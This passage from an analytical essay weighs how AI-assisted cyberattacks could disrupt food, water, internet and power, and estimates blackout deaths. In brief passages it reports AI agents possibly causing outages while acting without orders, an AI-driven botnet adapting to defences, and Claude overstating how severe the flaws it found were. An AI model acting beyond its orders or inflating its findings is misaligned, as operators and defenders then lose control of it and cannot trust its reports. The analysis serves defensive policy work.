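The shops had different owners and were hundreds of miles apart. If each of 10,000 shops had a 1 per cent chance of losing its refrigeration on a given night, and the failures were unrelated, about 100 would lose it. The chance of 700 losing it on the same night would be practically zero. But when shops use the same product with the same weakness, an attacker who learns how to disrupt one can do the same to the others.

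Many of the French shops used refrigeration controls from the Danish company Danfoss. Supermarkets connect their refrigeration to the internet so that staff can monitor hundreds of shops and get a warning before food spoils, and so that technicians can fix faults remotely, as a Swiss professor told Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis (2026) in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*.

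Retailers may not know what equipment they share. Coopérative U got its Danfoss system through its refrigeration contractors rather than from Danfoss itself, according to *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, a French account of a study by the data company IPinfo. A few days before the attack, IPinfo had found 1,331 Danfoss control pages open to the internet in France, more than the combined total for the 72 other countries and territories where it found any. About 85 per cent of the pages in France ran software with known flaws.

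The number of exposed systems also limited the attack. If each control page belonged to a different supermarket, the attackers could have reached about 13 per cent of French supermarkets. Owners then took most of the pages offline, leaving 316 by 14 October. The attackers also targeted other manufacturers' equipment, so the true limit was somewhat higher, but they probably could not have reached most shops.

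Some owners elsewhere did not act in time. On 2 November a second wave of attacks hit shops in at least eight countries, according to AFP's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026). The Straits Times reported more than 100 affected establishments. A Belgian refrigeration contractor had started securing its customers' systems after the French attack, but about 10 per cent were still not fixed three weeks later, including some in shops that the second wave hit.

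The effect on each chain was small:

| Chain | Shops affected in November |
|---|---|
| Carrefour, Belgium | About 15 of 700 |
| Coop, Sweden | 6 of about 800 |
| ICA, Sweden | 23, of which 8 threw food away |
| SuperValu, Ireland | 13 |
| Intermarché, Portugal | 7 |

ICA's affected shops had all connected their equipment outside the company's central network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. Their greater independence from head office made them easier to attack, because they used the same exposed product without that network's protection.

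Recovery was quick where staff noticed in time. At a butcher's shop in Athens, workers on an early shift found the problem at 4 a.m. and a technician regained control in two hours, with no harm to the meat. Employees of a French blood bank moved some of the blood to other cold stores.

Attackers could do more damage through a company that already has access to the equipment. Intermarché's owner said the Portuguese attack appeared to have targeted an outside firm that managed the refrigeration. That attack reached only seven shops, but a larger firm might manage thousands, including many whose equipment attackers could not find by searching the internet. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 showed how quickly a supplier can disable its customers' computers, even by accident.

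If AI makes it easy to write hacking tools for less common equipment, attackers could also attack several manufacturers' products on the same night. Buying from different manufacturers would then protect shops less than it does now.

### Distributors

Shops would run out of food without deliveries, even if every refrigerator worked. On 5 June 2025 United Natural Foods, a large North American distributor and the main supplier of the Whole Foods supermarket chain, discovered intruders in its computers and shut down parts of its network. It could not process orders normally, so some shops' shelves emptied. The company took about three weeks to restore its main systems and estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

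An intrusion into one company's office computers caused disruption that lasted much longer than the disruption to most of the French shops. Shops have to reset, clean and refill their freezers, while a distributor has to make sure the intruders have gone, rebuild its systems and catch up on orders before deliveries return to normal. Meanwhile, the distributor's staff can handle some orders by hand, and shops can order from other distributors that have spare lorries and stock.

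In the week of the French attack, Albert Heijn, a chain owned by the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize, shut down systems at several distribution centres as a precaution after an attempted intrusion. Home deliveries stopped and some supplies to shops were disrupted, but the shops stayed open. Nobody had linked the incident to the attack on refrigeration.

Food supplies would fail across a country only if attackers disabled several of the largest distributors at once, and for longer than shops could manage with other suppliers. That is more plausible where a few companies supply most supermarkets. Even there, the warehouses would still contain food, and staff without a working ordering system could send out basic goods by guessing what shops needed.

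### Connections, cloud services and name lookup

A lost connection, a cloud failure and a name-lookup failure can look the same on a phone, because in each case an app stops loading. Only a lost connection cuts people off from everything online, and even then customers of other internet providers can usually still get online.

Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began when software that managed the addresses of an important database service in Virginia left an address record empty, so other programs could not find the database. Amazon corrected the record in less than three hours. By then, services that relied on the database had developed problems of their own, and the last of them recovered about 15 hours after the fault began.

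Hackers came closest to cutting off a country when they attacked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023. They wiped thousands of its servers, and about 24 million customers lost service. Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm, the group behind the attacks on the Ukrainian grid, and said the hackers had been inside Kyivstar's network since at least May.

Kyivstar started restoring service the next day and finished on 20 December. If customers were without service for two days on average, the outage totalled about 1.15 billion person-hours, compared with 880 million for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. It almost certainly did less harm per hour than the blackout, because many people could switch to another operator and the electricity stayed on.

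Some countries depend on a single cable for most of their internet access. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption broke the only cable connecting Tonga to the rest of the world, and the main island had only limited satellite links for about five weeks until the cable was repaired. Most large countries have many cables and several providers, so an attacker would have to disable several of them at the same time to cut off the whole country.

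### Whether a botnet could keep the internet down

A botnet can make a service unreachable by flooding it with traffic. In October 2016 a botnet made up mostly of cameras and other household devices flooded Dyn, a company that handled name lookup for many large websites. Twitter, Netflix and other sites became hard to reach in much of the United States. The attack came in waves, and Dyn had dealt with it by the end of the day.

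Traffic floods are hard to sustain because they reveal their sources. Operators can filter the traffic, spread it over more computers, and ask internet providers to cut off the infected devices. Police and security companies can also seize the servers that control the botnet. A botnet run by AI agents might change its methods as fast as engineers blocked them, though nobody has tested this on a large scale. Each infected device would still need an internet connection, which its provider could cut.

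An outage would last longer if an attack destroyed equipment. Researchers at the network company Lumen found that within three days in October 2023, hackers permanently disabled more than 600,000 routers used by customers of one American internet provider. The provider could not repair the routers remotely and had to replace them. At 20,000 a day, replacing them all would take a month.

If hackers did this to a router model that several large providers used, millions of homes could be offline for weeks. Many of the people affected could still use their phones, unless the extra traffic overloaded the mobile networks. This seems a more realistic way to cause a lasting outage than Amodei's idea of a botnet that takes over the entire internet, because the routers would stay broken even if the attackers lost control of them.

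If a botnet kept spreading, operators could isolate whole networks. A provider can stop exchanging traffic with an infected network until engineers have cleaned it, and a country can cut its links abroad while keeping domestic traffic moving. Cutting those links would disrupt the many domestic apps that use cloud computers in other countries. But engineers could reconnect clean networks one at a time, so a general failure would probably shrink from day to day. It could last much longer if the botnet had also damaged the equipment that providers use to direct traffic, or if clean networks were reinfected as soon as engineers reconnected them.

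### Which failures would begin with electricity

| | Water | Food | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the spread | Separate pipes and utilities | Many shops and suppliers | Several providers and routes in most countries |
| What many places share | Controllers | Refrigeration systems and distributors | Routers, cloud providers and name lookup |
| Closest attack | More than 100 American facilities in July 2026 | About 700 French sites in October 2026 | 24 million Kyivstar customers in 2023 |
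| Time to recover | Hours in most reported cases | About two days for many shops, three weeks for a distributor | About a week for Kyivstar, longer where routers need replacing |
| Effect of a long national blackout | Supply stops as tanks and generators run out | Fresh and frozen food spoils, and payments and deliveries falter | Connections fail as batteries and generators run out |

Water depends most directly on the electricity grid. Attacks on individual water utilities may become common, but only a loss of power would be likely to stop most of a country's supply. Even without power, the better-prepared utilities would keep running for about a week.

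Internet access can fail over a wide area without a blackout, as it did for Kyivstar's customers. A long failure that affected every provider would be much more likely to start with the grid, because all providers need electricity. In the blackout of April 2025, internet traffic fell within hours by about 90 per cent in Portugal and 80 per cent in Spain, according to the network company Cloudflare. Some of this drop was from homes where the network still worked but the router had no power. Cloud services are less exposed to a blackout in their customers' country, since the computers may be abroad and large data centres have their own generators.

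Food depends less on any one system than water or internet access does. Hackers can spoil or delay food even while the grid is working, but so far shops have recovered before people ran short. In a national blackout, much of the dry and tinned food would still be there, and shops that could open and take cash could keep selling it until it ran out.

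## What holds attackers back

A hostile state could disrupt all four services by causing a long blackout. Chinese hackers may already have some of the access needed to cause one, but so far they have not cut off anyone's electricity in the United States. AI makes attacks cheaper, but attackers still have to want an outage, accept the likely consequences and get past the defences.

### Rival states

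Volt Typhoon, the best known of the Chinese groups, has been inside American water, energy, transport and communications networks for more than five years, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site summarising an Axios column. Another group, Salt Typhoon, obtained telephone companies' call records, which are useful for spying. Water systems hold little information worth stealing, so Volt Typhoon's presence in them looks more like preparation for a later conflict than spying.

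That is evidence of preparation, but not of a decision to attack. A state may want this kind of access for a crisis, just as it wants missiles, and hope never to use either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models a state that wants a "credible, quickly-activatable option" to black out much of the American grid during a future confrontation. The state could probably use that option only once, because the victims would then search their networks and remove the hackers.

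Van der Merwe, in a study for GovAI, and Nakasone both suggest that fear of retaliation restrains the most capable states outside active conflicts. If so, better AI may add little to the risk from these states, because they are not held back by a lack of skill. In peacetime, China could lose far more from sanctions or a military strike than it would gain from causing a blackout in the United States.

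The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can identify and hurt it, and if the attacker still has something to lose. Even then, it doesn't seem to stop smaller attacks. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, found it unclear whether deterrence had made attacks less frequent or less severe. There had been no catastrophic nationwide attack, but Russia and China in particular kept up low-level activity against Western infrastructure. Fear of retaliation may be why no catastrophic attack has happened, but the difficulty of carrying one out may also explain it.

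AI could make rival states more dangerous without making them more willing to attack. It could help them maintain secret access to many more sites, and an AI agent might cause an outage by mistake at any of them. The former officials and security experts whom Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

### War and mistaken identity

The threat of retaliation does less to deter a country already under attack. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* notes that British warnings about Iranian hackers intensified in early 2026, after the US-Israeli war against Iran and the killing of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the following months, hackers with suspected links to Iran stopped pumps at American waterworks, shut down a small British power plant and spoiled food in French shops.

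If Iran was responsible, the threat of further retaliation did not stop it from attacking, but the damage was modest. Iran may have held back to avoid a harsher response, or these may have been the worst attacks it could manage. The simple techniques used fit either explanation. Better AI would change little if Iran was holding back, but it could lead to much worse attacks if Iran was doing all it could.

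Hayden, the former CIA director, named Russia as a possible source of an unprecedented attack because he considered it "more desperate" than China. Russia's war in Ukraine shows what a state may do once fear of retaliation no longer restrains it much. Russia has cut off electricity there mostly with missiles and drones rather than hacking, but it cannot fire missiles at a NATO country without risking a much wider war. In Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026), Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai says that hacking lets states have a strategic effect "below the threshold of war" and that proving who did it is still difficult.

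AI could make it harder to identify attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states may be tempted to attack if they think the victim won't work out who was responsible. An attacker could use AI to remove clues, such as the traces of Farsi in the French supermarket attack, or to imitate another country's hackers. But investigators also have evidence from spies and intercepted messages, and a state planning a blackout would have to be confident that its role would stay secret for years.

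A victim might also punish the wrong country. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that difficulty in tracing AI-driven attacks could increase the risk of war. Before France blamed Iran for the supermarket attack, one computer engineer had suggested that an AI company's experiment caused it. Conversely, a government could mistake an outage caused by an AI agent acting without orders for a deliberate attack by the country where the agent was running. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios he was concerned about leaders relying on AI's account of an attack when deciding how to respond.

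### Criminals, terrorists and lone attackers

Most criminals want money, and a wide blackout would be a bad way to make it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models a small criminal group as about ten people with resources of around $1 million, who hope for ransoms averaging about $1 million. If they blacked out a large region, they might not receive a larger ransom, and intelligence services would join the police in looking for them.

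But criminals can cause an outage without wanting one, as they did at the Colonial Pipeline. AI may also make smaller victims worth attacking. If an attack costs a gang $200,000 in labour, it has no reason to attack a town that can pay only $50,000. If AI cuts the cost to $20,000, attacking the town becomes profitable. That would cause more outages at small utilities, but criminals would still have little reason to cause a national one.

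Terrorists may want as much disruption as possible. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that small non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. A group with no territory has no power stations that others could attack in return. Terrorists have mostly lacked the skill for such attacks, so AI could change more for them than for China or Russia. They may still prefer violence that is easier to film and claim, since people might mistake a stopped pump for an ordinary breakdown.

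Lone attackers may act out of anger, boredom or a wish to be noticed. Police can arrest them, but a teenager who breaks into a pump controller to see what happens may not have thought about prison. Potential lone attackers also far outnumber hostile states, so deterrence has to work almost every time. If AI gave 10,000 angry or bored people the means to stop a waterworks, and the threat of prison deterred 99.9 per cent of them, ten might still attack.

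Threats of punishment therefore work worst on some of the least skilled attackers. Defences work best on the same people.

### The race to fix flaws

When a defender finds a flaw in a piece of software, its maker publishes a fix, which customers must then install. Publishing the fix also reveals the flaw, because attackers can study what changed. Customers who have not installed the fix are therefore in more danger than before. A flaw that attackers find first is called a zero-day. In May 2026 Google reported the first case of hackers using AI to find and exploit one, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*.

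AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model before attackers had anything as good. The launch partners included Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations joined them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One of the first flaws the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The maintainers have fixed it.

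Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. In June it invited about 150 more organisations to join, and in October it moved the participants into a broader programme with three levels of access.

Fixing the flaws has been much slower. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain open-source software, who had confirmed fixes for 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger again when the project was nearly five months old:

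| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total | 26,153 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 |
| Reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |

Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher figure of 421 fixed, but that is still only 1.6 per cent of the total. Garrity also found that Claude had exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, still considers AI very useful for finding them. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic would not release the details.

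The numbers are low partly because Anthropic waits for people to check each finding before reporting it, so that maintainers don't waste time on false alarms. This checking is now the bottleneck. The ledger may also leave out flaws that large partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has focused more on writing fixes. By June, its Codex Security tool had scanned 30,000 collections of code and automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). That number is not comparable with Garrity's 202, which counts fixes listed individually in a public ledger. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* notes that many of Daybreak's findings are still confidential, so outsiders can check little.

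Fixing a single flaw can undo much of an attacker's work. Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a flaw in its Firefox browser that GPT-5.5 had helped find. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. They had presumably been relying on the same flaw or a similar one.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

The hedge fund Bridgewater thinks defenders are falling behind attackers. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days, and that attackers' use of zero-days has roughly doubled since the first open-weight models with strong hacking skills came out.

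Both figures come from Bridgewater's own analysis, which draws on CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws and on a record of incidents that the fund compiled from news reports, company filings and other disclosures. These sources include only attacks that somebody noticed. If more people are looking for attacks than a year ago, the number of known zero-days would rise even if attackers used no more of them.

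The cause of the surge in incidents is also uncertain. MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026) reports that it coincided with the release of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. But Glasswing and Daybreak were also helping to push the number of published flaws to a record in 2026, which gave attackers more fixes to study. Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used an earlier version of GLM to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

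Suppose Bridgewater's averages applied to every flaw that attackers exploit, and that fixes came out at random times. A company that installed fixes every 30 days would once have been just in time, but would now be exposed for an average of six days per flaw. A plant that installed fixes once a year would be exposed for an average of about 172 days, up from 154. Attackers' faster pace is a serious change for office computers, but makes less difference to a plant that was already installing fixes far too slowly.

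### What protects old equipment

Utilities are slow to update controllers because doing so can mean stopping the process a controller runs, and an untested fix can cause an outage. Many small utilities also have nobody to do the work. Kramer and colleagues describe them as below the "cyber poverty line", without the money, staff or expertise to protect themselves.

Some of the best protections don't require finding or fixing flaws. After the July attacks on water systems, US agencies advised utilities to disconnect operational technology (OT) from the internet where they could and to use strong passwords. These steps would have helped against the attackers' methods, which CBS News compared to looking for unlocked doors.

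**Disconnecting equipment** from the internet works however clever the attacker's AI is, because an AI agent cannot send commands to a controller it cannot reach. The attacker would need another way in, such as the office network, a supplier's laptop or a person on site. But technicians then have to drive to pumping stations they used to check from a screen. Utilities that need remote access can put the controller behind a separate protected connection, though attackers may find flaws in that connection.

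**Changing default passwords** removes the easiest way in. AI can look up a manufacturer's standard password in seconds, but it can't realistically guess a long random one. In Monterrey, a login screen stopped Claude. An attacker can still steal a strong password or find a flaw that bypasses the login, but either takes more work than looking up a default.

**Practising manual operation** limits the damage when other measures fail. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by the retired American army officer George Franco, suggests that the Colonial Pipeline's operators may not have prepared well enough to shut it down and restart it by hand. Franco recommends the military habit of having a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency method for every essential task. At a waterworks, these might be remote control, an on-site control panel,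 hand-operated valves and deliveries of bottled water. Staff have to rehearse switching between these methods so that they find problems, such as a valve that has rusted shut, before an attack.

These measures also help against accidents and against AI agents that act without orders. They are less effective against a state that already has hidden access, because its hackers may have valid passwords and a route through the office network. Manual operation would still help if the attackers had not damaged the pumps.

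### Help for utilities in 2026

Governments and companies offered utilities much more help in 2026, though little of it has published results.

| Who is helping | Money | Reach and results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mostly for use within six months | Utilities from 40 states and Washington, D.C. attended a meeting |
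| OpenAI, after the July water attacks | Up to $1 million in credits and technical help | Some teams fixed flaws while the water kept running, according to OpenAI |
| US and Texas governments with security companies, Project Watershed 250 | Free to utilities | A six-month pilot in Texas |
| US senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff | A proposed $600 million a year | A bill that would also set security standards for water systems |

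OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that the utilities at the meeting together serve more than half of Americans. But attending a meeting does not protect a utility, and OpenAI did not say how many had used its tools. Most of the billion dollars is access to OpenAI's own products, at prices OpenAI sets.

A waterworks with no security staff may benefit more from a technician's visit than from an AI model. OpenAI seems to recognise this and is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares security information among American state and local governments, to give an initial group of water systems and public bodies training and hands-on help.

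The Senate bill would go further by making security standards compulsory. If the government divided the $600 million equally among the country's 50,000 or so water systems, each would get $12,000 a year. That might pay for someone to disconnect exposed controllers and change passwords, but not for a full-time security specialist. Small utilities would probably have to share staff.

Other measures are less direct. An executive order in June put the US Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. The British government briefed the heads of energy companies after the July attack on the power plant. Japan has set aside ¥10 billion (about $63 million) for cyber defence, but it was responding to attacks on financial institutions.

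### Whether AI favours attack or defence

*Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI may help attackers more than defenders. The most capable models are expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to afford to check everything they own, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. Attar and Habib add that an attacker needs only one dangerous flaw that defenders haven't fixed. They also think AI coding tools are producing new software faster than anyone can secure it.

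CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform defence by finding flaws, detecting intruders and helping with repairs at machine speed, but only if governments and companies act quickly to get the tools to defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that small and medium-sized organizations with little money or expertise, which include much of critical infrastructure, stand to gain the most. It also warns that adding AI to critical systems can create new weaknesses and remove the people who now stand between an attacker and the equipment.

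A single flaw is more likely to be enough to steal data than to stop a power station. To cause a physical effect, an attacker usually has to get through several stages, and defenders can prevent it by blocking any one of them. A large electricity company with alert staff and separate safety systems has many chances to do so, while a small waterworks with a controller open to the internet may have only one.

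For new software, the case that AI favors defenders is fairly strong. A maker can check its code with AI before release, spread the cost over all its customers and send them fixes automatically. Attackers can search the same code, but they can find only the flaws that the maker's search missed. The growing volume of new code could cancel out this advantage if companies release it unchecked.

For old industrial equipment, AI currently favours attackers. They can already use AI against exposed devices, while a defender who finds a flaw in a fifteen-year-old controller may be unable to fix it, and better AI will not quickly change that. Utilities can still do a lot to protect old equipment by disconnecting it or putting it behind newer devices, and many could start this year. Replacing it will take much longer, and a controller that a waterworks installs in 2026 may still be running in 2040.

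## How many people a long outage would kill

If these defences failed and 100 million people lost power for a week, as in van der Merwe's scenario for GovAI, thousands would probably die. Past blackouts suggest roughly 7,000 to 17,000 deaths, depending mainly on the weather and how much help arrived. Hunger would cause almost none of these deaths. It would become a major cause of death only if the power stayed off for months across an area too large for outsiders to supply with enough food.

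### From hours to months

The first people in danger are those who rely on electric medical equipment at home, such as ventilators and oxygen machines. In New York City, 7.6 per cent of households include someone who uses such equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, though not all of it is life-sustaining. Traffic lights go out and lifts stop between floors. The research review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* also lists slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs as dangers.

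Heat or cold starts to kill within a day or two. So does carbon monoxide, an odorless gas that builds up when people run generators or barbecues indoors. Patients with kidney failure usually need dialysis three times a week, and clinics can't provide it without power and water. In New York's taller buildings, taps above about the sixth floor depend on electric pumps, so some residents lose water long before the city's supply fails.

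After a week or more, unsafe water becomes a bigger threat because many water utilities have used up their backup fuel. Hospitals run short of fuel too, and people with diabetes or heart disease run out of medicine. Hunger becomes a threat much later, since most adults can survive for weeks on very little food and a country's warehouses, farms and grain stores hold large supplies.

### What happened in four blackouts

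Officials usually count only the deaths that a doctor or coroner has linked to a disaster. Researchers can instead estimate excess deaths by comparing the number of people who died with the number expected from earlier years. Official counts miss many deaths from heart attacks, while excess-death estimates can include deaths unrelated to the disaster.

Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, estimated that about 90 extra people died in New York on the two days of the 2003 blackout. They fitted a statistical model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for the weather, the season and the day of the week. Accidental deaths during the blackout were 122 per cent higher than the model would have predicted without it, and deaths from disease were 25 per cent higher. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so Anderson and Bell ruled out the possibility that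 the blackout had killed only people who would have died a few days later anyway.

**Texas, 2021.** The state's final count for the February storm was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) gives the main causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hypothermia and other effects of cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by interrupted dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
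| Fire | 10 |

BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week alone, with a range of 426 to 978. HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reports that Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who specialises in excess deaths, later put the toll at 814. The state replied that its own figure was a count and the others were statistical exercises.

The higher estimates are more convincing. Texas DSHS (2021), the health department's report, counted a death only if a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm, and only about a dozen of the state's 254 counties have a medical examiner's office. Eula Piangenti, 89, lost her oxygen supply for about 18 hours and died soon after the power returned. The medical examiner first recorded the cause as heart failure and changed it to the storm only after a reporter called. Deaths from heart disease across Texas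 rose by more than 200 that week.

**Puerto Rico, 2017.** Hurricane Maria left much of the island without power for months. The government first reported 64 deaths. Later estimates were far higher:

- Researchers at George Washington University, whom the government had commissioned, estimated 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018. The government adopted this figure.
- A Harvard team surveyed about 3,300 households and estimated 4,645 deaths by the end of 2017. The households had reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane, so the margin of error was enormous, from 793 to 8,498.
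- A review of the various estimates, which *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* describes, settled on 3,000 to 3,500 after allowing for the many people who had left the island.

The first count was so low partly because Puerto Rico had not adopted the American procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. The Harvard figure is the least precise of the three, but the survey also covered causes of death, and households blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

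**Spain and Portugal, 2025.** Officials confirmed eight deaths from the April blackout, four of them involving carbon monoxide or fire. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for more than half. The excess was no longer clear over the full week, possibly because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. Portugal had no clear increase.

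Even the Spanish figure may be partly chance. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar 147 excess deaths in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, but their range included zero. Eleven of the 162 three-day periods they compared, taken from the same weeks of several years, had more excess deaths than the blackout did.

### The outage or the weather

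Some of the Texas deaths, including many of those on icy roads, would have happened without the outage. But BuzzFeed News found no similar rise in deaths in neighbouring states that had the storm without such widespread outages, and Karlinsky concludes that the outage caused most of the excess deaths. The comparison isn't perfect, because homes in those states may have been better prepared for the cold.

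A fairer test is to compare nursing homes that lost power with homes that kept it. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* did this for Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017, and found that mortality among residents of the homes without power was roughly 25 per cent higher after a week and 10 per cent higher after a month. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* also found higher mortality in the 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water in 2021.

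Research from Tokyo is less consistent. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11 per cent rise in deaths over three days after a typhoon cut the power there in 2019, while *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage in the same metropolitan area had little effect on mortality.

Cold weather and a loss of power do far more harm together than either does alone. Most people can survive a freezing night in a heated home, or a mild night without heating. Spain and Portugal lost power on a mild spring day, which probably saved many lives, but an attacker could choose to cut the power in midwinter.

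### A toll for the week-long blackout

Deaths per person-hour of outage give a rough comparison of these events. I assume that New Yorkers lost power for a day on average and Spaniards for ten hours. In Texas, more than two-thirds of the population lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and the households in the Harvard survey had no power for an average of 84 days.

| Outage | Excess deaths | Person-hours | Deaths per million person-hours |
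|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 450 million | 0.4 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 2,975 | 6.7 billion | 0.4 |
| New York, 2003 | 90 | 190 million | 0.5 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 to 814 | 840 million | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The rates are surprisingly close for outages that lasted from ten hours to several months. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the hurricane itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico and the Spanish figure is very uncertain. Multiplying the rates by the 16.8 billion person-hours in van der Merwe's scenario gives about 7,000 to 17,000 deaths. About 17,000 out of 100 million Americans die in a normal week, so at the high end the blackout would double the number of deaths.

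The true figure could be lower in mild weather, or higher because an outage that size would leave fewer people able to help. Emergency crews in Texas usually get reinforcements from other cities, but in 2021 the whole state was in trouble. "There was no one coming," said Darrell Pile, who helps coordinate disaster response around Houston.

### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

Some people go much further and warn that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. The claim comes from the debate about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electrical equipment over a vast area.

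At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Republican congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's forthcoming novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack kills about 90 per cent of Americans within a year. He asked William Graham, chair of the official commission on the EMP threat, whether that was realistic. Graham said there was no experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, but that about 30 million could probably survive in a mainly rural economy. Graham and his colleague Peter Pry later repeated the 90 per cent figure in their own testimony, which made it sound like an official finding.

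The figure rests on a novel and a quick judgement about how many people the land could support. The judgement has some basis, because American cities depend on electricity for their water and on lorries for their food. But the United States had 76 million people in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity. Americans then had horses, coal-fired trains and farming skills that most Americans now lack, though modern Americans have better seeds and know far more about disease.

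At the rates in the table, a year-long outage across the entire country would kill about 1 million to 3 million people, or less than 1 per cent of the population. That estimate is probably far too low, because all four places received food and fuel from outside. But for the death toll to reach 90 per cent, almost every attempt to repair the grid, move food and bring in aid would have to fail for a year.

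A cyberattack would also leave most lorries, radios and diesel generators working, which an EMP might not. The research institute EPRI concluded in 2019 that an EMP from a single high-altitude explosion could black out a region, but that even that would probably damage relatively few large transformers.

### Feeding people without industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Moersdorf and colleagues modelled what would happen to maize, rice, soybean and wheat harvests if the whole world lost electricity and industry. In their model, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Once those stocks were gone, yields were 35 to 48 per cent below normal, and some regions lost up to 75 per cent.

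That would be the worst famine risk in modern history, but the world would still have food. Over a third of the calories in the world's crops now go to animals, and people could eat much of that grain instead. An earlier study, *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole and colleagues, 2016), argued that feeding everyone would be technically possible if people also wasted less food and planted more land.

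The studies' crucial assumption is that people would cooperate and could still move the food. Surplus maize in Iowa can't feed New York if the trains have stopped and nobody can refine diesel. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether enough food could exist than about how many people would get it.

### When a disaster counts as a catastrophe

AI laws and company policies set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers incidents that a model materially contributes to. OpenAI's threshold comes from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The highest figures in this table come from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

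| Threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion |

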